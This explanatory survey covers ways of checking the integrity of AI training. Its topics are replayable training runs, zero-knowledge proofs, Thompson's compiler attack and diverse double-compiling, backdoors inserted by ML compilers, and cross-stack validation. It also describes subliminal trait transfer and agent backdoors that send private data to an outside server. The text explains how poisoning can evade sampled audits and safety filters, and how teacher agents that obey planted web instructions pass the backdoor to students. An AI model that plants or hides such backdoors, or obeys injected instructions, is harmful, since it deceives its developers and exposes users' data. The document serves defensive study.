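In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, applied the idea to a full pretraining run. They trained Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about 28 days. The company published the dataset, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer GPU, or even a CPU, and compare its hash with the published one. The order of the data depends only on a published seed, so one machine can reconstruct what all 48 GPUs processed.

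One machine can't realistically replay the whole run. At the speeds the paper reports, a single H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for all 80,957 steps. Gensyn plans for many people to check a few steps each, so the guarantee is complete only when they have covered every step.

Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines, not counting the time spent on hashing. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored 50.1 on a set of ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo.

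The weights, data and recipes for OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are also public. Someone with enough computing power could repeat those training runs and get a similar model, but not the same weights. The similar model could still serve as a reference for the comparisons of weights and activations described earlier, but it couldn't prove that nobody had altered the published checkpoint.

Most of the models that companies download come with too little information for an outsider to repeat the training. The developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM release the weights but keep some of their data or methods private.

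### Checking a sample of the steps

Replaying a random sample of steps takes less computation than repeating the whole run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to its records by publishing hashes of them before the auditor draws the steps to check, so it can't behave honestly on just those steps. In separate tests, the team exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

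If the auditor checks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 5 percent when the provider altered one step and 41 percent when it altered ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported statistics. The unusual steps included 9 of 15 with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 in which the provider had skipped the update. Choosing steps this way shortened the audit by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates but lengthened it by 38 percent in a test with skipped updates. A step with a few poisoned examples may not look unusual either.

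Liu and Sharma move the checking to the trainer's side. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and a program running alongside the training replays a random 1 percent of the steps. With this system, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19 percent longer. It almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning.

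That result depends on how the attacker spreads the poison. If k steps contain undeclared data and the program replays each step with probability 1 percent, it catches at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^k

Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to implant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chance of detection is 92 percent if each document is in a different training step, but under 10 percent if they are all packed into ten steps, although the model might not learn the backdoor as well that way. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly. The practical version of their method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

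### The cost at frontier scale

Repeating a run on the same type of hardware is much easier than repeating it on any hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. Determinism can slow the attention gradient calculation in each training step by up to 37.9 percent, and the paper offers a faster method. Developers have their own reasons to want determinism, such as debugging. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses bit-by-bit comparison to debug large training runs.

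The larger expense is the second run, since a full repeat would cost about as much as the original. Published estimates for training Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, range from $60 million to $120 million. Hatta concludes that, at 2026 prices, it is not meaningful to demand full reproducibility of a trillion-weight model from most organisations. The developer would also have to show its data and weights to the checker.

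A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both problems. It lets a trainer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs, and a verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation. But these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. A newer system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds per step to prove adapter fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about a month.

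In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a less compute-intensive design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer publishes hashes of the data, starting weights and procedure before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. A separate device records traffic between the training machines. An auditor then picks random steps, and the trainer reruns them and proves that the results match the hashes.

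For a model the size of Llama 3.1, they estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate was that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Only parts of the new estimate come from measurements. In a test of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, making the run deterministic added 1.6 to 8.2 percent. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many leading models depend on both.

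Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving a checkpoint's performance on test text rather than the training run itself. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses the text, and the trainer proves how well that checkpoint predicts it. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with just over a billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. As a way to find backdoors, this is ordinary testing with a guarantee that nobody swapped the model, so it will miss any trigger that the auditor doesn't include in the text.

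### What a match proves

If a full rerun produces weights with the same hash as the published ones, then the declared data, code, settings and random numbers are enough to produce those weights. The match rules out undeclared training data and any later edit to the weights.

Repeating the training run can also rule out the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which depend on tampered random numbers. The declared procedure has to specify a standard random number generator and a published seed, because tampered numbers would not match that generator's output.

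As with hardware certificates, a match doesn't show that the inputs are clean, because an honest rerun on poisoned data will reproduce the backdoor exactly. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the parties have declared from the scope of their method. Repeating the run gives the defender training data to inspect, which is easier to read than weights, and anyone can search a published dataset for suspicious text. But Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, and a poisoned document may not look suspicious.

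The training software is also an input. Both the original Open-1B run and the audits depend on RepOps, a library that Gensyn describes as proprietary. If RepOps, or the compiler that built it, inserted a backdoor during training, a rerun with the same tools could insert it again, and the hashes would still match. Detecting the backdoor this way would require a rerun with independently built tools.

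## Compilers that reproduce a backdoor, and checking them with a second compiler

A compiler translates source code, the code people write and read, into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a computer runs. A compiler is itself an executable, so something had to compile it. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and build each new version with the previous one. A compromise can then pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source code.

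The compilers that build training libraries carry the same risk.

### How a compromise outlives its source code

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made the problem widely known in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He first gave a harmless example. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want it to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognize "\v", so they write the character's number, 11, into the source and compile a new version. The new version recognizes "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler inherits it from the executable that compiled it.

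Thompson used the same effect to hide a backdoor. His compromised compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it put both behaviours into the new compiler. He could then restore the clean source, and anyone who compiled it with the compromised executable got another compromised compiler. This is a self-reproducing payload, meaning one that also copies itself into further tools.

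Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He added that he could have put the backdoor in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that such backdoors are harder to detect in lower-level programs.

Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system, and he tried it on real users. Wheeler recounts in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. The users noticed this clue, which a more careful attacker would not have left, and experimented until the self-copying broke. Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

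Attackers have since compromised development tools on a large scale. In 2015, some developers installed a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to the apps they built. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected. The developers' own source code was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

### Diverse double-compiling

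In a short 1998 posting, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009) developed the idea into a full method, with a proof and demonstrations, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Suppose a defender has downloaded a compiler called Maple, together with its source code. Maple's developers say that they built it with an earlier compiler made from the same source. The defender also has Birch, an unrelated compiler for the same language. The check goes as follows:

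1. The defender compiles Maple's source with Maple and confirms that the result is identical to Maple. A compromised Maple would pass this test too. Its purpose is to confirm that the defender has the right source, settings and libraries.
2. Birch compiles Maple's source. Call the result Maple-1.
3. Maple-1 compiles Maple's source again. Call the result Maple-2.
4. The defender compares Maple-2 with Maple, bit for bit.

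The table gives made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, for the four programs.

| Program | Where it came from | Hash if Maple is clean | Hash if Maple is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | Downloaded | 7c1e | e083 |
| Birch | Unrelated developers | 40b2 | 40b2 |
| Maple-1 | Birch compiled Maple's source | d95a | d95a |
| Maple-2 | Maple-1 compiled Maple's source | 7c1e | 7c1e |

Maple-1 almost never matches Maple, because two compilers almost always produce different machine code from the same source. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will produce different executables from it, but both executables must print 4. Similarly, Maple-1 and a clean Maple contain different instructions but carry out the same translation, so both must produce the same file, Maple-2, from the same source. If Maple is compromised, Maple-2 is still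 clean because Maple was not used to make it, and its hash differs from Maple's.

Some compilers come from a parent with different source code, such as an older version. The first compilation then has to use the parent's source. Write c(s, k) for the executable that compiler k produces from source s. If s_P is the parent's source, s_A the suspect compiler's source and c_T the second compiler, the defender computes

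stage 2 = c(s_A, c(s_P, c_T))

and compares it with the suspect executable.

### Assumptions, matches and mismatches

The method needs three things:

- The defender has the source code of the suspect compiler and of its parent, and knows how the developers built them.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, so it always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that writes the current time into its output breaks this rule unless the defender can control or allow for the timestamp. The second compiler doesn't have to be deterministic.
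- The second compiler can translate the parent's source correctly and contains nothing that would corrupt this particular result. The same goes for the computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files.

The second compiler can be slow or lack features, and it can even be malicious in ways that don't affect the check.

If these assumptions hold, a match proves that the suspect executable corresponds to its source. Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, had an automated prover find the proof, and verified it with a separate proof checker. The proof does not show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read the source. Programmers do that routinely, but auditing an executable the size of a compiler is rarely practical.

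A mismatch is harder to interpret. A second proof shows that the two files are identical under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. The suspect compiler may be compromised, the defender may have used the wrong version of a library, or one of the compilers may have an ordinary bug. The defender has to trace the difference to its cause.

Wheeler argues that the defender doesn't have to rely on Birch alone, because an attacker would have to compromise both compilers so that they lead to the same corrupt file. The defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, keep the choice secret, and repeat the check with others. Replacing Maple with Birch instead would lose this advantage, because everything would again depend on one compiler.

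Another objection comes from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification often fail on the same inputs. Wheeler answers that the only inputs that matter in this check are the source code of the suspect compiler and its parent. Two compilers might share a bug in handling that code, but they are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying compromise by accident.

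### The compilers that passed and the one that failed

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers: the small C compiler tcc, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately compromised version of that Lisp compiler, and GCC, which is widely used in industry. The method exposed the compromised one. Only one of the compilers was malicious, but the general argument rests on the proof, and the demonstrations mainly show that the proof's assumptions can hold for real software.

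The tcc check ran into a defect in how a compiler converted 8-bit numbers. Several attempts to check GCC failed at first, although Wheeler had expected them to succeed, and he and a colleague had to find out why. He also found that organisations often don't record enough about a build for anyone to repeat it exactly.

As far as Wheeler knows, GNU Mes, a small C compiler, was the first program that other people publicly checked this way. Its developers built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only modest confidence, because most of the checks relied on GCC and the distributions shared components such as the Linux kernel.

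### Starting from a program small enough to read

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number of executables that need checking. Most operating systems use a collection of ready-made executables to build everything else. For GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, that collection used to take up about 250 MB, which its developers consider nearly impossible to audit.

They reduced it in three steps. The third, announced in GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), replaced the ready-made copies of GNU Mes and its companion tools with a 357-byte program. This program does little more than read pairs of hexadecimal digits and write the corresponding bytes. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a compiler for simple C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which builds tcc. From tcc, the chain continues through old versions of GCC to modern ones. More than 22,000 packages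 trace back to the 357-byte program.

The chain still had gaps. A 25 MiB executable, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, controlled the first builds. The bootstrap covered only x86 processors and had to run on an existing Linux kernel.

NixOS, another distribution, added a similar bootstrap to its standard build environment in January 2026. Reproducible Builds (2026) credits a bachelor's thesis. However, in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, the student who wrote the thesis says that its code was not ready to merge, and another contributor points to a separate version that had just been merged. In the project's chat, *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (NixOS, 2026), a developer listed what the bootstrap still could not build from source: the hardware and its firmware, a running kernel, the Nix build software and the seed. The thesis offers a way to build the kernel and Nix from source too. According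 to the same chat, the Rust compiler still started from prebuilt executables.

Debian had no full-source bootstrap in February 2026. That month, in *Please review the draft for January's report*, Debian developer Levsen (2026) looked forward to having one "eventually".

A bootstrappable build leaves fewer executables to trust, and diverse double-compiling can check those that remain, as the GNU Mes developers did.

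### Compromise when a model is compiled

A machine-learning compiler may convert a trained model into machine code for the chip it will run on. Researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that this compiler can detect what kind of model it is handling, such as one for images or text, and add a backdoor with a suitable trigger. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, compares this result to Thompson's.

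*ImpNet*, by Eleanor Clifford and colleagues, found that checks on the training data and training process miss a backdoor added during compilation, because it enters after training (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*). A defender can reliably detect some of these backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserted them. Checking the hash of the original checkpoint does not reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker never changes that file.

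The Cambridge team concluded that trusting a model requires provenance for the whole chain, including the data and their order, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware. The conclusion is sound, but the requirement is hard to meet because buyers often lack records even for the data and their order.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) also traces this kind of attack back to Thompson, and places it in a wider group of backdoors that change a model's computation graph and leave its weights alone. In one experiment it describes, researchers reset every weight in an image model and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor in the architecture still worked on 96.2 percent of triggered inputs, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2 percent. In a user study, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed the added part of the network.

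Inspecting a model's computation graph can reveal a crudely added backdoor, but Childress and colleagues report that compiler-level backdoors often evade such inspection and that scalable defences remain elusive. A commercial scanner has flagged suspicious structures in published models, but no public analysis has shown that any of them can be triggered.

A machine-learning compiler is an ordinary program, so a defender with its source could use diverse double-compiling to check that the executable matches the source. If the malicious code is in the source, the check will pass and a reviewer has to find it. Compiling the same model with two different machine-learning compilers is less helpful, because even honest ones produce different machine code. The defender could compare the two compiled models' outputs, but would need to include the trigger among the test inputs.

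### Why two training programs won't give the same weights

A training stack is the software that carries out training, from the code that prepares the text to the code that multiplies matrices. A defender who distrusts one stack could retrain the model on another written by different people. The weights would not match, because the two stacks would round numbers differently.

Compilers differ just as much, but diverse double-compiling removes the differences with a second compilation. This works because the first compilation produces a compiler, which the defender can run on the same source. A trained language model is not a training program, so there is no equivalent second step.

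A defender could still use exact comparison to check whether a compiler had interfered with training. If a training library fixes the order of its calculations, as RepOps does, the defender could build it with two unrelated compilers and repeat the same training steps with each build. Matching weights would be evidence that neither compiler had interfered. The defender would need the library's source code, and both runs might still share a GPU driver and the same kind of chip.

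For stacks written independently, the alternative is to compare how training progresses. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, did this with PyTorch, the most familiar training framework, and Numbat, which they wrote themselves in the language Zig. They trained an adapter for a Qwen model with 600 million weights on 168,574 medical questions and answers. Both stacks followed one written specification, which they compared at four levels:

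| Level | What they compared | Kind of agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Single operations, and the untrained model's loss | Very close |
| Loading | Each weight after loading the model | Very close |
| Text preparation | The tokens each stack made from the same record | Exact |
| Training | Loss on text held out of training, and the size of the gradients | Close throughout |

The untrained model's loss on the two stacks agreed to six decimal places. During training, the team measured the loss on the same 512 held-out examples every 250 steps, which gave 42 comparisons. The losses differed by 0.134 percent on average and by 0.316 percent at most. The median gradient sizes were 3.238 and 3.240.

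Tran and Dang treat the 12 sign changes in the difference as evidence that neither stack was biased. That evidence is weak, because random, independent differences would change sign about 20 times in 41 opportunities, and Numbat's loss was lower on average by 0.078 percent. Successive measurements in one run are not independent, so these results don't prove a bias either. Tran and Dang used one random seed and never measured how much two runs on the same stack differ, so it is unclear whether 0.134 percent is small.

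### Seventeen accidental faults

The project exposed 17 faults, five of which caused an outright failure. In the most damaging one, a stack formatted the training conversations in a generic layout instead of the one the base model had learned. Correcting this changed held-out loss by 0.15, while correcting two arithmetic faults changed it by only 0.0003. The ordinary training measurements had looked normal before these corrections.

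Tran and Dang also ran Numbat from several programming languages, and they credit this with revealing four faults. Go, for example, can move a task between processor threads partway through, which broke Numbat's record of whether to calculate gradients. They generally advise choosing a second implementation for the ways it differs from the first, since six programs that call the same arithmetic code test that arithmetic only once.

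The evidence about which check finds which fault is weaker. Tran and Dang reconstructed it from their development records and did not reintroduce the faults to test each check. For seven of the 17 faults, their summary does not list any of the five types of check as having found the fault. It also shows that comparing the training runs exposed one of the four faults they describe as reachable only by changing language.

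A second paper, Tran and Dang (2026), in *Numbat*, describes the framework and a longer test. They trained an object detector with 25.9 million weights from scratch and compared it with a widely used implementation. An early attempt had stalled at about a fifth of the target score for 43 passes through the data, even though it didn't crash and the loss was falling. Through the comparison, they found ten silent differences in the training recipe, such as starting weights drawn from too wide a range. After they corrected these, the detector scored 0.4956 on the standard accuracy measure, against a published 0.502.

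These results support using a second stack to find mistakes. It is also practical on a single GPU, where Numbat trained about as fast as PyTorch. On the three GPUs used for the detector, Numbat was slower even after optimisation, processing about 108 images a second compared with 154 for the reference.

### Would the comparison find a planted fault?

An accidental fault usually affects ordinary inputs. The wrong conversation layout changed every training example, so the loss on ordinary medical text rose. A test on 512 medical questions would probably miss a dormant backdoor, because the backdoor barely affects ordinary inputs and the questions are unlikely to contain its trigger.

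The comparison is also too coarse to detect small effects. The average gap between the two stacks was about 0.003 in held-out loss, ten times the effect of the two arithmetic faults. A malicious change with an effect smaller than that gap could pass as an ordinary difference between the stacks.

Diverse double-compiling compares every byte of an executable, including code that has never run, so it doesn't have this weakness. Wheeler's answer to Knight and Leveson doesn't carry over to models either, because a model has to behave properly on anything a user might send, while only one set of inputs matters in a compiler check.

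The two stacks have separate code, but they are not fully independent. Numbat uses Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips, so a compromise in that library or in the GPU driver could affect both stacks. When the detector's results disagreed with the reference, Tran and Dang always changed Numbat to match. This is reasonable when reproducing a trusted recipe, but if someone had planted a visible change in the reference, Tran and Dang would have copied it into Numbat.

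The exact checks are more promising. If a compromised tool added text to some training examples, comparing the tokens from both stacks would reveal the additions, provided the defender compared every record. Tran and Dang suggest checking a handful of records, which would probably miss a few hundred poisoned examples in a large dataset. Preparing text takes far less computation than training on it, so a full comparison should be practical.

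A second stack could also provide a reference model. If only one toolchain is compromised, the model from the other should lack the backdoor, and the defender could use it to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. Tran and Dang did not test this, and they planted no backdoors. Adding a known backdoor to one stack and running every check would directly measure how well the checks detect backdoors, which the accidental faults in their study cannot do. Even a perfect result would apply only to compromised tools, not to poisoned data.

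## Hidden traits that pass from one model to the next

Thompson's compromised compiler could infect the next one because developers use existing compilers to build new ones. Developers now train language models on text from other language models, so a hidden behaviour might spread in a similar way.

A backdoor persists if it still works after a developer fine-tunes the model that contains it. A trait is inherited if a new model picks it up from data that an older model generated, without receiving any of the older model's weights. Neither involves copying a whole model to another machine. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), reported in October that small models may be able to do that within months on devices such as smart ovens.

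### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result for defenders in *Malice in Agentland*. They planted backdoors in agents that use business tools or browse the web, and the agents sent private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared.

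After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the tool-using agents still showed the backdoored behavior on more than 90 percent of triggered tasks. The web agents showed it on all of them, even after training on a clean version of the originally poisoned dataset. Poisoned examples had made up a quarter to a half of the original training data, which may partly explain why the backdoors persisted.

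Reinforcement learning didn't stop the attack either. In a separate test with 5 percent poisoned data, three passes of training on clean tasks raised task success from 35.4 to 45.3 percent but barely changed attack success, which went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The training rewarded only task completion, so an agent that leaked data while completing its task lost no reward.

The team also used *Watch the Weights* to monitor the agents' inputs. It caught every attack but also flagged 97 percent of harmless tool tasks and 100 percent of harmless web tasks, so its alarms barely distinguished attacks from harmless tasks. This happened because the calibration data didn't resemble the agents' real work closely enough. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that fully removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved.

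### Subliminal learning

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to give small, cheap models some of the abilities of large ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

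1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

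*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning text instead of numbers.

A control student trains the same way, but on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, as in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). If only the first student comes to prefer owls, training on numbers can't by itself be the reason.

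The effect can be large. In one of Nief and colleagues' replications, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. Madl (2026) shows why with a derivation in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

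Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on an input x differ by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how each output responds to each weight. A student that trains to reduce the squared difference takes a first step d in the direction

d ∝ average over x of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

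Δ · d ∝ average over x of ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step points at least partly towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The only exception is when the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for those inputs, which makes the overlap zero. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, so the argument no longer works.

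Madl points out that the theorem doesn't determine how much of the trait the student picks up. The theorem also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but many of the experiments used an instruction to give the teacher its trait.

As the theorem suggests, Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

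| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The gap nearly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base. However, those probabilities include the teacher's probability for the word "bear", so much of this transfer was not hidden in unrelated data. When the team removed animal names from the calculation in a related test,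 almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

### When the trait does not get through

Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained students through adapters of a suitable size, and not when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they called it an artifact of adapters. That description is too strong, because Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

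The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9 percent.

Scrambling the data is not a dependable defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each occurred, they still got 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

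### A backdoor passed on through numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dormant behaviour can pass to a student in the same way as a favourite animal, which is easier to discover by asking. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences from those teachers, with no names or French in the students' training data.

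The teachers used French on 95.5 percent of prompts with female names, and the students on 23.5 percent. Neither used it on prompts with male names or no name. The students also used French on 20.2 percent of prompts with female names that the teachers had never seen in training, so they had learned part of the general rule.

The three students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent. The setup favoured transfer because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities and the team kept only the half of the answers most typical of the teacher. A student that learned from finished text alone needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17.0 percent and ended at 8.5 percent. The experiment shows that a backdoor can pass through unrelated data, but not that this is likely to happen by accident.

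### Poisoned demonstrations from a teacher agent

Teacher agents can pass on a backdoor more directly. Developers often have a strong agent perform tasks, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues planted malicious instructions in some of the web pages and tool outputs that a teacher agent would encounter. When the teacher obeyed them, its mistake became a training example, so the attacker didn't need access to the dataset.

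The poisoned recordings made up 5 percent of the tool-use examples and 2.3 percent of the web-browsing examples, which another model had already screened for quality. Before fine-tuning, the student agents obeyed the planted text 17 percent of the time in the tool tasks and 41 percent in the web tasks. After fine-tuning, those rates rose to 100 and 92 percent. The agents also became much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer judging them by those tasks would have been satisfied.

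Unlike the number sequences, these recordings visibly contain the malicious text, so a filter could in principle find it. The team ran four safety filters over the data.

| Filter | Poisoned web examples caught | Clean web examples flagged | Poisoned tool examples caught | Clean tool examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
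| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard did well on the web data but would still have left in more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. In a related test, 225 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to begin working. GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly flagged addresses and card numbers, which are normal in shopping tasks. Two filters that checked the finished agent as it worked barely helped. Attack success stayed at 100 percent in the tool tasks and at 85 percent or more in the web tasks.

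### Whether inheritance is self-reproduction

An inherited trait spreads only if someone trains a new model on the old one's output. This doesn't rule it out as a self-reproducing payload, because Thompson's compiler backdoor also needed someone to compile the next version. But unlike that backdoor, which was copied intact each time, an inherited trait is usually weaker in the new model than in the old one.

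If each generation keeps a fraction r of the trait, a trait of strength s₀ falls to s₀rⁿ after n generations. The trait lasts indefinitely only if r reaches 1, or approaches 1 fast enough. The students in the French experiment kept about a quarter of their teachers' backdoor. At that rate, the payload would appear on less than 2 percent of triggered prompts after three generations.

Vo and colleagues tracked a trait over ten generations, and r was not constant. They fine-tuned three Qwen models with 7 billion weights to prefer owls and started a chain from each. Every later model was a fresh copy of the same base, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent, an average relative loss of about 10 percent per generation after the first.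 The loss slowed over time. The untrained base never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish. The researchers also picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' output passed the numbers-only filter. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little data passed the filter and the trait died out.

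The trait could also be present without showing. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. The researchers then took the average difference between a student's activations and the base model's, and added it to the base model's activations as it ran. With this change, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers, still without the system prompt.

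Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, repeatedly trained models on text that openly displayed a trait, such as superstitious optimism. When each round began from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, it grew in only 12. But it grew reliably when the same model was trained round after round to prefer its own recent answers. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this.

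The traits passed along these chains were preferences and personas, which a tester can detect by questioning the model. Neither study tracked a dormant backdoor past the first student model or mixed in data from other sources, as is done in real training sets. The evidence so far supports the claim that models inherit traits with some loss, but not that a payload can sustain itself.

### What a defender can check

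A developer who buys or downloads generated data can ask which model produced it. If that model and the student share a base model, the student is more likely to inherit a hidden trait, at least when it learns from finished text. Testing the teacher for a trait is a limited guide to how much of it the student will pick up. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

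A developer needs to know where training data came from, because inspecting the data may not reveal a hidden trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed hidden sympathies between model families through ordinary text. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried, including paraphrasing every example, reliably stopped the transfer. When the data are recordings of an agent's work, the developer also needs to know which websites and tools the teacher model used, since an attacker may control some of them.

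Training a second student from a different base model could provide a comparison that lacks the trait. Dubiński and colleagues found support for this when they tried to pass on the ability to count letters. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control. But Tang and Draganov showed that a trait can reach both students, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the data are clean.

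A better-controlled comparison keeps the base model the same and changes the teacher. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compares each student with one trained on matching data from a teacher without the trait. To do this, a defender needs a teacher without the trait and has to know which trait to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so even a good guess about the teacher's trait can miss what the student learned.

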